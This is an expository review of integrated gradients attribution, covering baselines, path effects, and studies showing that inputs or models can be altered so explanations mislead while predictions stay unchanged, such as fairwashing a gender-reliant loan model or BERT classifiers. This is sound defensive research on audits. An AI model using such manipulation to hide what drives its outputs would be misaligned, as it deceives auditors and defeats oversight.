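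*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose blood sugar level is 0. With a baseline of all zeros, IG gives blood sugar no credit for the high predicted risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal. The inventors of IG knew about this property and regarded it as correct, since a missing feature should not earn credit. That is reasonable when the baseline value means "missing", but a black baseline also gives no credit to the black pixels on a jet, which are evidence for the jet.

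The effect also occurs with baselines other than black or zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests IG on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, using the average state as the baseline. IG assigned little importance to all three variables near the centre of the system's range, where states differ least from the average.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives on Inception V4, a network that classifies photographs, and each had a drawback:

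- The valid image farthest from the input has no pixels in common with it, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, which the analyst can offset by averaging over many noise images.
- Averaging over images from the training data, a method called expected gradients, avoids a single blind colour but needs more samples to converge.

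The last two also require the analyst to choose a distribution of baselines, and the article asks whether this merely postpones the problem.

To compare the baselines, the researchers took 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the output fell. The training-image and uniform-noise baselines did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a baseline does better when the test represents missing pixels in the same way. In another test, the researchers covered a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random scores. The researchers do not name a best baseline.

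No single baseline did best for every type of image in a later comparison, either. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well IG's scores matched regions that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Replacing a black baseline with an average over two random ones improved the match from 0.655 to 0.689 for photographs but reduced it from 0.833 to 0.791 for retinal scans.

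### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, devised a test in which the data change but the network's behaviour does not. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers added a fixed vector m to every input and replaced b with b − w·m. The unit then computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

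so the shift cancels, and every later layer receives what it received before. The two networks have the same weights, gradients and predictions. An attribution method passes if it also gives the same scores for both.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tests whether attributions stay the same when pixel values are shifted from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, using a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The plain gradient passed. The gradient multiplied by the input failed because the input had changed. IG passed when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the dataset, because that value shifts with the data. It failed with a baseline of zeros because zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one.

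A less uniform shift made IG fail with both baselines. When the researchers added a checkerboard to every image, it appeared in the attributions because neither baseline contained it. They also made a shift from a drawing of a cat, limited to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and the IG attributions for the digit then showed a cat.

An analyst who knows about the shift can fix these failures by adding m to the baseline as well as the input. The difference between them then stays the same and each point on the path has the same gradient as before, so IG passes for every m. The test is therefore consistent with the theorem that IG gives the same scores in Fahrenheit and Celsius, because the theorem assumes that the user converts the baseline too. The test does show that an instruction such as "use zeros" has no fixed meaning. Zero is black in a raw photograph but the average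 value in standardised data, so an analyst who keeps the software's default may not know what the input is being compared with.

### What a straight path picks up

Even with a sensible baseline, the points between it and the input can cause problems. Sarpong and Commey note that a straight path from a zero baseline can begin far from the training data, where training does little to constrain the gradients. A large part of the attribution can come from this region. In the examples that Sturmfels and colleagues plotted, the output rose quickly while the image was still dark and then levelled off. Averaging across 100 photographs, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) found in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* that IG assigns most of its attribution early in the path, when the image is still far from the input.

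They also isolated the effect in two dimensions. They placed a small bump in a function's output, moved it in a circle around the origin, and recorded the IG scores at the point (1, 1), which was always far from the bump. The scores changed substantially as the bump crossed the straight path from the baseline to that point. Murphy and Shrestha call these effects "shadows". A bump just to one side of the path creates a slope across it, which can add credit to one feature and subtract it from the other without changing the total.

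IG also adds up gradients over the later, saturated part of the path, which causes a different problem. In one photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues examined, the output barely changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradient remained large. Large positive and negative contributions from different pixels can cancel, which keeps the output level. But each pixel's own contributions build up along the path, because gradients at different points tend to be similar, so irrelevant pixels can accumulate attribution. The sine function with scores of +10 and −10, described earlier, is an extreme case.

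Completeness cannot detect this noise, so Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for it with closed loops. Each loop ran from an image through two random points and back, and they added up the IG scores for its three straight segments. They argued that each pixel's total should be zero, because every loop has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 loops, IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of their own method, depending on the network.

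The error in that test comes partly from noise and partly from the path dependence that the product example already showed. For x₁·x₂, which is a smooth function, the loop from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and straight back to (0, 0) gives x₁ a total of −0.5 and x₂ a total of +0.5. A method that produces smaller scores will also tend to have a smaller squared error.

Salek and Enguehard used a simpler test, a network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, known as half-moons. The network's output barely changes except at the boundary between the crescents, so it is nearly the same for all points well inside one crescent. With the baseline at (−0.5, −0.5), IG still gave some of these points very different scores, with a large positive score for one coordinate offset by a large negative score for the other.

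Their summary measure ranks the points by the total size of each point's scores, then calculates what share of the top half the network assigns to the class being explained. Averaged over the noise levels tested, the share was 81% for IG, 50% for random scores and 89% for their own method. Occlusion, which does not use a path, reached 87%. IG therefore did much better than chance even in an example chosen to show its faults. The measure assumes that points with equal outputs should have scores of equal total size, which is plausible for this network but not a general rule.

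### Repairs that change the path

Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, typically the lowest 10%, towards their final values, which avoids some of the steep regions that a straight line crosses. On photographs classified by an Inception network, the match with human-marked regions rose from 0.655 for IG to 0.712, but on 165 retinal scans it fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 "anchor" points raised the retinal figure to 0.863, but the user must then choose the number of anchors as well as a baseline. Guided IG also reached 60% on the half-moons measure, well below IG. Its steps have to run in sequence, and in Salek and Enguehard's timings it took about five seconds per image, compared with one second for IG.

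Salek and Enguehard propose following a geodesic, the shortest path under a measure of distance that counts steps through steep parts of the model as longer. On 100 photographs, they hid the highest-scoring pixels and measured the average fall in the predicted probability, summarised over different amounts of hiding. The result was 0.27 for the geodesic method, 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for random scores. The geodesic method took about 840 seconds per image and still used a black baseline.

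The theory behind it has a flaw. The paper claims that a path is a geodesic if and only if the absolute values of its scores add up to the size of the change in output, so that no scores offset each other. But for f = x₁ − x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path gives the scores 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1. No path can satisfy the condition, and none should, because x₂ does lower the output.

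The choice of path also remains open. Under the paper's definition, a path's length is the total amount the output rises and falls along it. If the output is higher at the input than at the baseline, every path along which it never falls is therefore equally short. For x₁·x₂, the straight line and both routes around the corner are all geodesics, and they give the three different answers from the start of this section. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but the ambiguity extends well beyond those regions. In practice, the result depends on how the algorithm searches for a path, including a setting that balances staying near the straight line against avoiding steep gradients.

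### Repairs that change the reference or the weights

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, replaces the points on the path with probability distributions. It starts with a broad distribution of possible inputs, narrows it around the actual input, and divides the change in the model's average output among the features. Averaging reduces the influence of any distant bump, and the shadows became weaker but did not disappear.

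On 1,000 photographs and a ResNet-50 network, Reveal-IG improved most over IG on tests that use the sign of the scores. When pixels with positive scores were added or removed in order, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 and IG 0.076. A second test measures how well the scores of a random group of pixels predict the change in output when the group is removed. IG scored 0.020 on this test and Reveal-IG 0.080, which is still close to zero. Results on three tabular datasets were mixed. Reveal-IG's scores were two to three times more stable than IG's under small changes to the input, but KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP based on sampling, was better on all three datasets at predicting the direction in which features move the output.

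Reveal-IG takes about seven times as long as IG on images and around 1,000 times as long on one of the tabular datasets, where it needs 1.5 seconds per example. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that the main choice is now the family of distributions rather than the baseline. Their distributions treat features as independent, so the model still receives unnatural inputs, such as images of pure noise or table rows that combine values from different people. With Reveal-IG, completeness applies to the average output around the input rather than to the prediction.

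*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) keeps the straight path but changes how each step's credit is divided. Features with larger squared gradients get larger shares, and a temperature parameter controls how unequal the shares are. This adds about 25% to the computation per step. On one network, the largest change in the scores under small perturbations of the image was 0.69 with IG and 0.000086 with the new method, about 8,000 times smaller. After adjusting for the size of the scores and of the perturbation, it was 28 times smaller. On tests of whether the highest-ranked pixels affect the output, the new method outperformed the strongest alternative by an average of only 0.44%.

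Its stability has a drawback that the benchmarks can hide, which is that features the model ignores also get credit. The formula for the shares never gives exactly zero, so every feature gets some credit whenever the output changes. For a model f = x₁ with a second, unused feature, the recommended temperature of 3 gives x₁ 58% of the credit and the unused feature 42%. In a photograph with many thousands of pixels, the amount per ignored pixel is tiny, and the ranking may still be useful. But unlike in IG, a non-zero score doesn't guarantee that the function depends on the feature. At a very high temperature, every feature would get the same share, so the scores would be extremely stable but useless. The scores also still depend on the baseline. Replacing black with Gaussian noise cut the overlap between the scores and the object by three quarters on one network and hardly changed it on another.

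*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) involves a similar trade-off. It averages over baselines spread along the straight-line path, which reduces the variance caused by gradient noise to a third. But this gives less weight to the early part of the path, where most of the rise in output often occurs. In the one-ReLU example of saturation, where IG correctly gives the only feature the full credit of 1, this average gives it 0.25.

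In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) choose a reference prediction instead of a reference image. This prediction gives every class the same probability, and an algorithm searches for a path of images that leads to it. The user no longer has to decide what a missing pixel looks like, but many images could produce the same prediction, and the search settings determine which one the path reaches. The reference prediction is also still a choice, because a user could instead pick one that favours a particular alternative class, as Martino and Tschiatschek note.

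### Is the baseline part of the question?

The defence that IG explains a difference from a baseline also applies to these results, because changing the baseline changes the question and so should change the answer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes this argument and notes that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes the question clear. The defence is right for the product example. The output is higher at (1, 1) than at (1, 0) because of x₂, which doesn't conflict with the answer for (0, 1). A rejected loan applicant might likewise want a comparison with a particular approved applicant, which a method without a baseline could not provide.

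The reply works only if the analyst discloses and justifies the baseline, because a baseline can also conceal a feature. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcodes. If the lender compares each rejected applicant with an approved one from the same postcode, the postcode will always score 0. That score is correct for this comparison, but a regulator who sees only the scores could conclude that the model ignores postcodes. The baseline must also be a meaningful point of comparison. The geoscience paper warns that an average state may never occur in the physical system, in which case the model's output there may be a poor reference.

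The reply also does not justify the path. Someone who asks why two applicants received different decisions has specified both applicants but has not asked about those in between. If one owns a home and the other does not, the straight line runs through applicants who own half a home, and the model's gradients at those points help determine the scores. An analyst can recompute the scores with several defensible baselines. If the ranking holds, it is less likely to depend on one odd baseline, but all the scores still rely on straight lines through inputs that may never occur.

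## Experiments that change the explanation but not the prediction

An analyst can change IG scores by choosing another baseline or path. Even after the analyst has fixed both, other people can change the scores without changing the network's answers. Someone who controls the input can alter a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and someone who controls the network can adjust the network itself. These experiments show the reverse of the impossibility theorem, which concerned identical scores for models that behave differently near an input.

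### Altered inputs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou began this line of research with *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They took 512 photographs that a compact network called SqueezeNet classified correctly, all from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They altered each photograph almost imperceptibly without changing the predicted label, then counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 and compared the full pixel rankings. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the alteration moved the focus of the IG map from the truck to a cloud above it.

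IG was harder to mislead than the other two attribution methods, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT. The same was true for a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes.

Random noise of the same small size also changed the fine detail of the explanations, even though it was not designed to. For all three methods, on average, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000 after the noise was added. (Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in an image of 50,000 would share about 2%.) The noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so it matters more to a reader who interprets individual pixels than to one who looks at broad regions.

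*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an image can be altered to produce a chosen attribution map without changing its classification. In one example, a photograph of a dog was altered so that its map looked like the map for a photograph of a cat. The tests covered six methods, including IG, with 100 random ImageNet images for each, on the VGG-16 network. Three other networks gave comparable results. The classification never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001 for every method. By three measures of similarity, the maps closely resembled their targets.

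Completeness offers no protection, because the output stays almost the same and the IG scores still add up to nearly the same total.

In more recent work that needed less access to the network, *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) used only a classifier's predictions and explanations. They tested ResNet-18, a conventional image network, and ViT-B16, a transformer, and measured the change in IG's scores as the sum of the absolute changes divided by the total size of the original scores. At one strength of alteration, the scores changed by 71.5% on ResNet-18 and 76.8% on ViT-B16, while the network's confidence in its prediction changed by three to four percentage points on average.

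For comparison, random noise of the same nominal strength changed IG's scores by 63.0% on ResNet-18 and 33.1% on ViT-B16. Most of the effect on ResNet-18 could therefore come from changing the image at all, and at the weakest strengths noise changed the scores more than the deliberate alteration did. The ViT-B16 result is better evidence of manipulation, although the deliberately altered images also differed more from the originals than the noisy ones did. The measure also has a weakness, because doubling every score would count as a 100% change even though the ranking stayed the same.

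IG had no consistent advantage over the plain gradient in this study. At the strength quoted above, the plain gradient's scores changed by 68.9% on ResNet-18, slightly less than IG's, and by 84.7% on ViT-B16, somewhat more than IG's.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, extended the question to vision-language models by studying CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions. They examined maps that show how well each patch of an image matches a phrase. They did not test IG because they considered gradient-based maps often unstable for models of this type.

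The main measure was overlap, the number of patches in both the old and new top sets divided by the number in either. It fell to between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet, and to between 0.73 and 0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. This means that six or seven of every ten top patches stayed in the top set on ImageNet, and eight or nine on Flickr30k. No class probability moved by more than 0.004, but this does not guarantee that the predicted label stayed the same, because some ordinary attacks in the same paper changed the label while moving probabilities by only 0.0014. The study shows that the general problem persists in newer models, but it is not evidence about IG.

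### Why a tiny change can move the scores

All the images that receive the same output from a network form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. The more sharply the surface curves, the more the gradient turns over a given distance along it. Where the curve is sharp, a short step along the surface can give different pixels the largest scores without changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the plain gradient, when scaled to a fixed length, changes by at most the largest nearby curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface.

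The large number of pixels makes the problem worse, as Ghorbani and colleagues explain. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 150,000 colour values, with equal weights of about 0.0026, so that the squares of the weights sum to 1. Raising every value by 0.001 raises the sum by about 0.39, several hundred times the change in any one value. Curvature too slight to matter when one pixel changes can therefore have a large effect when all of them change a little.

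A small change to the input can shift all of IG's credit from one feature to another without changing the output. For the function max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1.01), IG gives the scores (0, 1.01) because x₂ is larger all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Changing each feature by 0.01, to (1.01, 1), leaves the output at 1.01 but makes x₁ larger all along the path, so the scores become (1.01, 0).

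IG is often steadier than this because it averages gradients over many points. With the baseline (0.5, 0), x₁ is larger than x₂ for about 98% of the path to (1, 1.01), and their IG scores are 0.49 and 0.02. For the input (1.01, 1), the scores are 0.51 and 0. The plain gradient at the input flips from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in both versions of the example, whereas IG flips only when the whole path runs close to the kink at x₁ = x₂.

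Averaging also helps because the baseline stays fixed when the input moves, so a point halfway along the path moves only half as far. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives limits on how much plain gradients and IG can change when the input to a one-layer network changes. If we adjust for IG multiplying gradients by the distance from the baseline, the part of its limit that depends on curvature is half as large as the plain gradient's. IG's limit also has a term for the steepness of the function, because the multiplier changes with the input. This fits the finding that IG was harder to manipulate in the 2017 experiments, but limits derived for one layer may not hold for a deep network.

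### Two models that agree on all the data

Altering the model opens a different route, which does not depend on curvature at all. Suppose that x₂ = x₁ in every example that a model will ever receive. Consider two models:

f(x) = x₁

g(x) = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data, the models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁) agree on all of it for any number c, because the extra term in g is always zero. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), integrated gradients (IG) multiplies each model's constant gradient by a change of 1 in each feature, which gives scores of (1, 0) for f and (1 − c, c) for g. If c = 1, all the credit in g goes to x₂, and if c = 3, the scores are −2 and 3.

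The baseline, the input and every point between them satisfy x₂ = x₁, so f and g have the same output everywhere on IG's path. Their scores differ because each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature while holding the other fixed, which never happens in the data. The data determine the sum of the two scores, which is 1, but not how the credit is divided. Implementation invariance does not apply, because f and g have different outputs at (1, 0).

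This can happen without anyone tampering with a model. If an engineer uses gradient descent to train w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on data where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. To match f on the data, the weights must sum to 1. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 therefore become 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping the starting weights gives 0.3 and 0.7. IG gives those weights as its scores. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often close but not identical, and training does little to determine how a network should respond if one changes without the other.

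Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, apply the idea to a bank model that decides on loans mostly by gender, with a weight of 0.9 compared with 0.1 for income. They add taxes paid as a feature, and add to the model's output a large multiple of the difference between 0.4 × income and taxes. Taxes are always 40% of income in the example, so this term is zero for every applicant and no decision changes. Yet the explanations now appear to show that income and taxes matter and gender does not. For this simple model and a zero baseline, IG gives the same scores as the gradient multiplied by the input.

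The score for gender has not changed, but income and taxes now have very large scores of opposite sign that almost cancel. A chart that scales all the bars to a fixed total therefore shrinks the bar for gender to nearly nothing. An auditor who looked at the raw numbers, or added the scores for income and taxes, would still see the discrimination.

### Altered image classifiers

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that a large network's explanations can be changed with little effect on its predictions. They adjusted three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, so that the explanations highlighted the edges of every picture, or highlighted a fire engine when explaining the label "African elephant". The effect carried over to images not used to make the change. The accuracy of the networks' first choice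 fell by about two percentage points.

The experiments covered layer-wise relevance propagation, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network to mark broad regions of an image. They did not include integrated gradients, so the results are not direct evidence against it. The altered networks also lost two points of accuracy, so they gave different answers on some images.

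Anders and colleagues did test IG, and their results show most clearly that someone can alter a model to control its IG scores. Using MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, they adjusted networks so that the attribution map for every image showed the number 42. The similarity between the maps and this target was around 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the examples they show, a single altered network produced the false map under the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and IG.

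| Data | Original accuracy | Accuracy after altering the network to change its IG scores |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.95% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.62% |

Someone who checked only the accuracy on the first two datasets would have no reason for suspicion. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops by more than the 0.2% the paper reports overall, but by less than one percentage point.

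The general theorem in the same paper explains why attributions can be manipulated so much. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. Training on real images determines how the output changes within that part, but most directions lead out of it, and someone can freely choose the slopes in those directions. The theorem covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not IG, whose scores depend on slopes along an entire path. For deep networks, the case against IG therefore depends on the experiments.

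### IG held up better on text

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model, by adding a component with large, misleading gradients and almost no influence on the answer. One version was meant to make the first word of every text look like the most important. Its predictions on film reviews matched those of the original classifier 99% of the time. The table shows how often the first word received the highest score.

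| Task | Plain gradient, before | Plain gradient, after | IG, before | IG, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Telling surgeons from physicians by their biographies | 5.8% | 97.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

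The most practical test used the biographies. The researchers had trained this classifier on unbalanced data so that it would rely on gender. Before the alteration, the plain gradient gave words such as "he" and "her" 15% more credit than the average word. Afterwards it gave them 56% less, which would hide the bias from an auditor. IG still exposed the bias, giving the same words 43% more credit than average before the alteration and 54% more afterwards.

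Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, since the altered and original models are nearly equivalent. But the axiom applies only to models that are exactly equivalent, so it cannot be the full explanation. The sine function, for example, changed the output by at most 0.01 but had scores of +10 and −10.

Because IG is linear, the altered model's scores are roughly the original scores plus those of the added component. IG also satisfies completeness, so the component's scores add up to almost zero. If the component responds mainly to one word, the other words' scores are too small to offset a large score for that word, so its score must be small too. Consistent with this, when the researchers applied IG to the component alone, the first word had the highest score in every film review. The scores reflected the component's dependence on that word but were too small to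 matter beside those of the original model.

This also suggests how the protection can fail. When the researchers retrained the original network as well, to weaken its own gradients, IG ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of film reviews. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the figure rose only to 5.6%. In a test with an LSTM, an older type of language network, IG ranked the first word highest slightly less often than before, but that word's average share of the credit rose from 5% to 18%.

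The text and image results are compatible. Wang and colleagues targeted the gradient and then checked whether other methods were affected, whereas Anders and colleagues adjusted networks to manipulate IG itself. An image also has thousands of pixels whose positive and negative scores can offset one another. Sarpong and Commey summarise the research as showing that manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps with a negligible effect on the prediction. The image experiments support this for IG, but the text experiments show that a manipulation that defeats the plain gradient may leave IG almost unchanged.

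### Is IG describing the altered model correctly?

A defender of IG can point out that an altered model is a different function. In the two-feature example with c = 1, g is x₂, and scores of (0, 1) describe it exactly. The two models differ on the input (1, 0), where f gives 1 and g gives 0. If the bank's tax rate changed, its original and altered models would start to make different decisions, and the large scores for income and taxes would have been an accurate warning of that.

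Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that the plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. The same argument applies to IG, whose scores are correct for each path. In the max example, x₂ is the larger feature at (1, 1.01) and x₁ is the larger at (1.01, 1).

This reply shows that IG did not miscalculate, but the scores are still unsafe to use in an audit. A network that shows the number 42 in every attribution map may well respond to those pixels on strange inputs. However, its outputs on real clothing are almost the same as the original network's, so the 42 cannot be the reason it recognises a shirt. Scores that accurately describe the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can therefore mislead someone who wants to know how it treats real ones. Whether attributions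 should follow the model or the data is a wider dispute, but in this case the person being audited can exploit the difference.

The reply is also weaker when an outsider alters the input. A doctor who sees two scans that look identical and receive the same diagnosis will expect the same explanation for both. If the IG maps differ, both may be correct, but neither gives the doctor a reason for the diagnosis that would still hold after a trivial change to the scan.

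### Smoother activations

The first defence, from Dombrowski and colleagues, reduces curvature by computing the explanation from a copy of the network in which a smooth function, softplus, replaces each ReLU. The original network still makes the predictions. Their limit on how much the plain gradient can change between nearby inputs shrinks in proportion as softplus is made smoother.

The max example shows how this can help IG. One can write max(x₁, x₂) as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and replace the ReLU with a moderately smooth softplus:

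x₁ + (1/10) × log(1 + exp(10(x₂ − x₁)))

With the baseline (0, 0), the scores for (1, 1.01) are now about 0.49 and 0.52. For (1.01, 1), they are 0.52 and 0.49. Each score still changes between the two inputs, but only by 0.03 instead of 1.01.

Dombrowski and colleagues report that smoothing restored the original maps of altered images for all six methods, including IG. Smoothed explanations were also harder to manipulate, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. However, their theorem covers only the plain gradient, and a smoothed explanation describes a slightly different function from the one in use. In the example, the smoothed scores add up to 1.005, while the real output rises by 1.01. Both features also get about half the credit, although the real function depends on only one of them at each input.

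### Adversarial training

Engineers can also change the network itself through adversarial training, which means training it on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Bhusal and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Random noise changed the attribution maps of the adversarially trained networks less than those of normally trained networks.

A second measure, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the network's outputs, moved the other way. Lower values are better. For IG on FashionMNIST, the ratio rose from 7.26 to 9.19 after adversarial training, and fell only to 8.56 when the researchers also smoothed the network's internal signals. The changes on the other two datasets were much smaller. The ratio can rise because the outputs have become steadier, even if the explanations are as stable as before, so the increase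 is less worrying than it first appears.

Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.9% to 79.9% on FashionMNIST and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. In a study that used the plain gradient rather than IG, people rated the maps from the smoothed, adversarially trained networks as more trustworthy. The stability results for IG concern random noise, so they do not establish that adversarial training would stop someone from deliberately changing IG's scores.

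### Projecting onto the data

Smoothing and adversarial training offer little protection against a dishonest developer, who controls how the network is built. Anders and colleagues propose a defence for that case, which keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary.

When x₂ = x₁, the data lie on a diagonal line. The gradient of g is (1 − c, c), and its projection onto that line is (1/2, 1/2) for any c. Projected IG therefore gives f and g the same scores, so the manipulation has no effect. However, projected IG no longer guarantees that an unused feature scores zero. It gives x₂ half the credit for the output of f = x₁, even though f ignores x₂.

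For IG, the projection removes the manipulation exactly only if the baseline and every point on the path lie on the data, and a black baseline image usually does not. Anders and colleagues therefore used the input's projection at every point on the path, which they found worked better in practice. On the image datasets, the projected maps of the original and altered networks looked alike. They were also considerably harder to control, even when the researchers altered a network specifically to get around the defence.

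Someone also has to work out which directions lie along the data. For CIFAR-10, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the researchers describe it as computationally demanding and difficult for datasets such as ImageNet. An auditor could retrain a suspect model to try to remove any manipulation, but Wang and colleagues point out that retraining changes the model, so a different explanation afterwards would not prove that anyone had tampered with the original one. They recommend comparing several explanation methods that work in different ways. Methods that use only a model's outputs, such as SHAP and LIME, are unaffected by misleading gradients, although other researchers have fooled those two in other ways.

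## Tests on models built by hand to follow a known rule

Suppose a network predicts whether molecules are toxic, and IG gives a high score to a carbon atom that chemists consider harmless. The score may be wrong about what the network used. Or the score may be right and the flaw is in the network, which learned a shortcut because that carbon was common among the toxic molecules in its training data. A researcher can't tell which from the score alone, so testing IG requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features the network uses.

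When researchers don't know which pixels a network uses, they often test attribution methods by inserting or deleting pixels in order of their scores, which creates unnatural inputs. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much those inputs affect the results. They set the weights of an image network by hand, so they knew which pixels it used. They then ranked several attribution methods twice, once against the known answer and once with an insertion test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42, where 1 means full agreement. Trained networks often respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, and when the researchers built that behaviour into their network, the correlation fell to 0.02. With a deletion test, the correlation fell less, from 0.61 to 0.47.

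### Networks that detect a known group of atoms

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand so that each detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. A graph neural network treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and each layer updates every atom with information from its neighbours. The motifs range from a carbon bonded to a chlorine to a long chain that takes seven layers to detect. They come from a published list of 4,860 patterns found in biologically active compounds. The researchers considered only the 1,655 patterns without rings, because standard graph neural networks cannot in general detect specific rings.

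These networks had no training data to learn a shortcut from, but their designers could still have made mistakes. The researchers therefore tested each network on molecules from PubChem, a public database. They used all the molecules that contain the network's motif, or up to five million of them, and more than five million that do not. The second group included near misses, which share at least half of the motif's chemical fingerprint. No network made an error. A hidden flaw in the rule is therefore an unlikely explanation for odd scores, although the researchers acknowledge that these tests are not a formal proof.

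The design also provides a sound baseline. An atom's message to its neighbour is the product of terms from the sender, the receiver and the bond. An atom whose features are all zero therefore can't send or receive messages, and the network's output is the same as if that atom were absent. This means that a baseline of zeros represents absence, which a black image often does not.

After the last layer, the network has to turn the atoms' features into one answer. It multiplies together the final features of each atom i to get a number pᵢ, which is positive only if that atom marks an occurrence of the motif. Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of each network, which combine these numbers differently:

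max readout = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

product readout = max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − p₁) × … × max(0, 1 − pₙ))

The max and product readouts are both positive exactly when at least one pᵢ is positive. If a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradient of the max readout passes through only one copy, so the other gets no credit. The product readout allows both copies to get credit, and its output was exactly 0 or 1 for every molecule tested, but it saturates once any pᵢ reaches 1.

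### How IG and its rivals scored

For each molecule, the correct answer is the set of atoms that belong to any occurrence of the motif. The researchers summed the absolute values of the scores for each atom's features, then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen non-motif atom, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every motif atom scores higher than every non-motif atom, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

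The researchers compared IG with six other methods. Shapley value sampling estimates the Shapley rule from a limited number of random orderings. SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are designed for graphs and look for the part that accounts for the prediction. In the last column of the table, a motif counts only if the method ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested.

| Method | Mean AUROC, max readout | Mean AUROC, product readout | Motifs always ranked perfectly, product readout |
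|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 | 11 of 14 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 of 14 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 of 14 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0 of 14 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0 of 14 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 1 of 14 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 of 14 |

With the max readout, IG was no better than the plain gradient. Its lowest score, 0.870, was for a carbon bonded to one hydrogen and three other atoms, a motif that can easily occur several times in a molecule. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. If a molecule contains two copies of a motif, the network would still detect it after either copy was removed, so the rule that both deserve credit is a convention.

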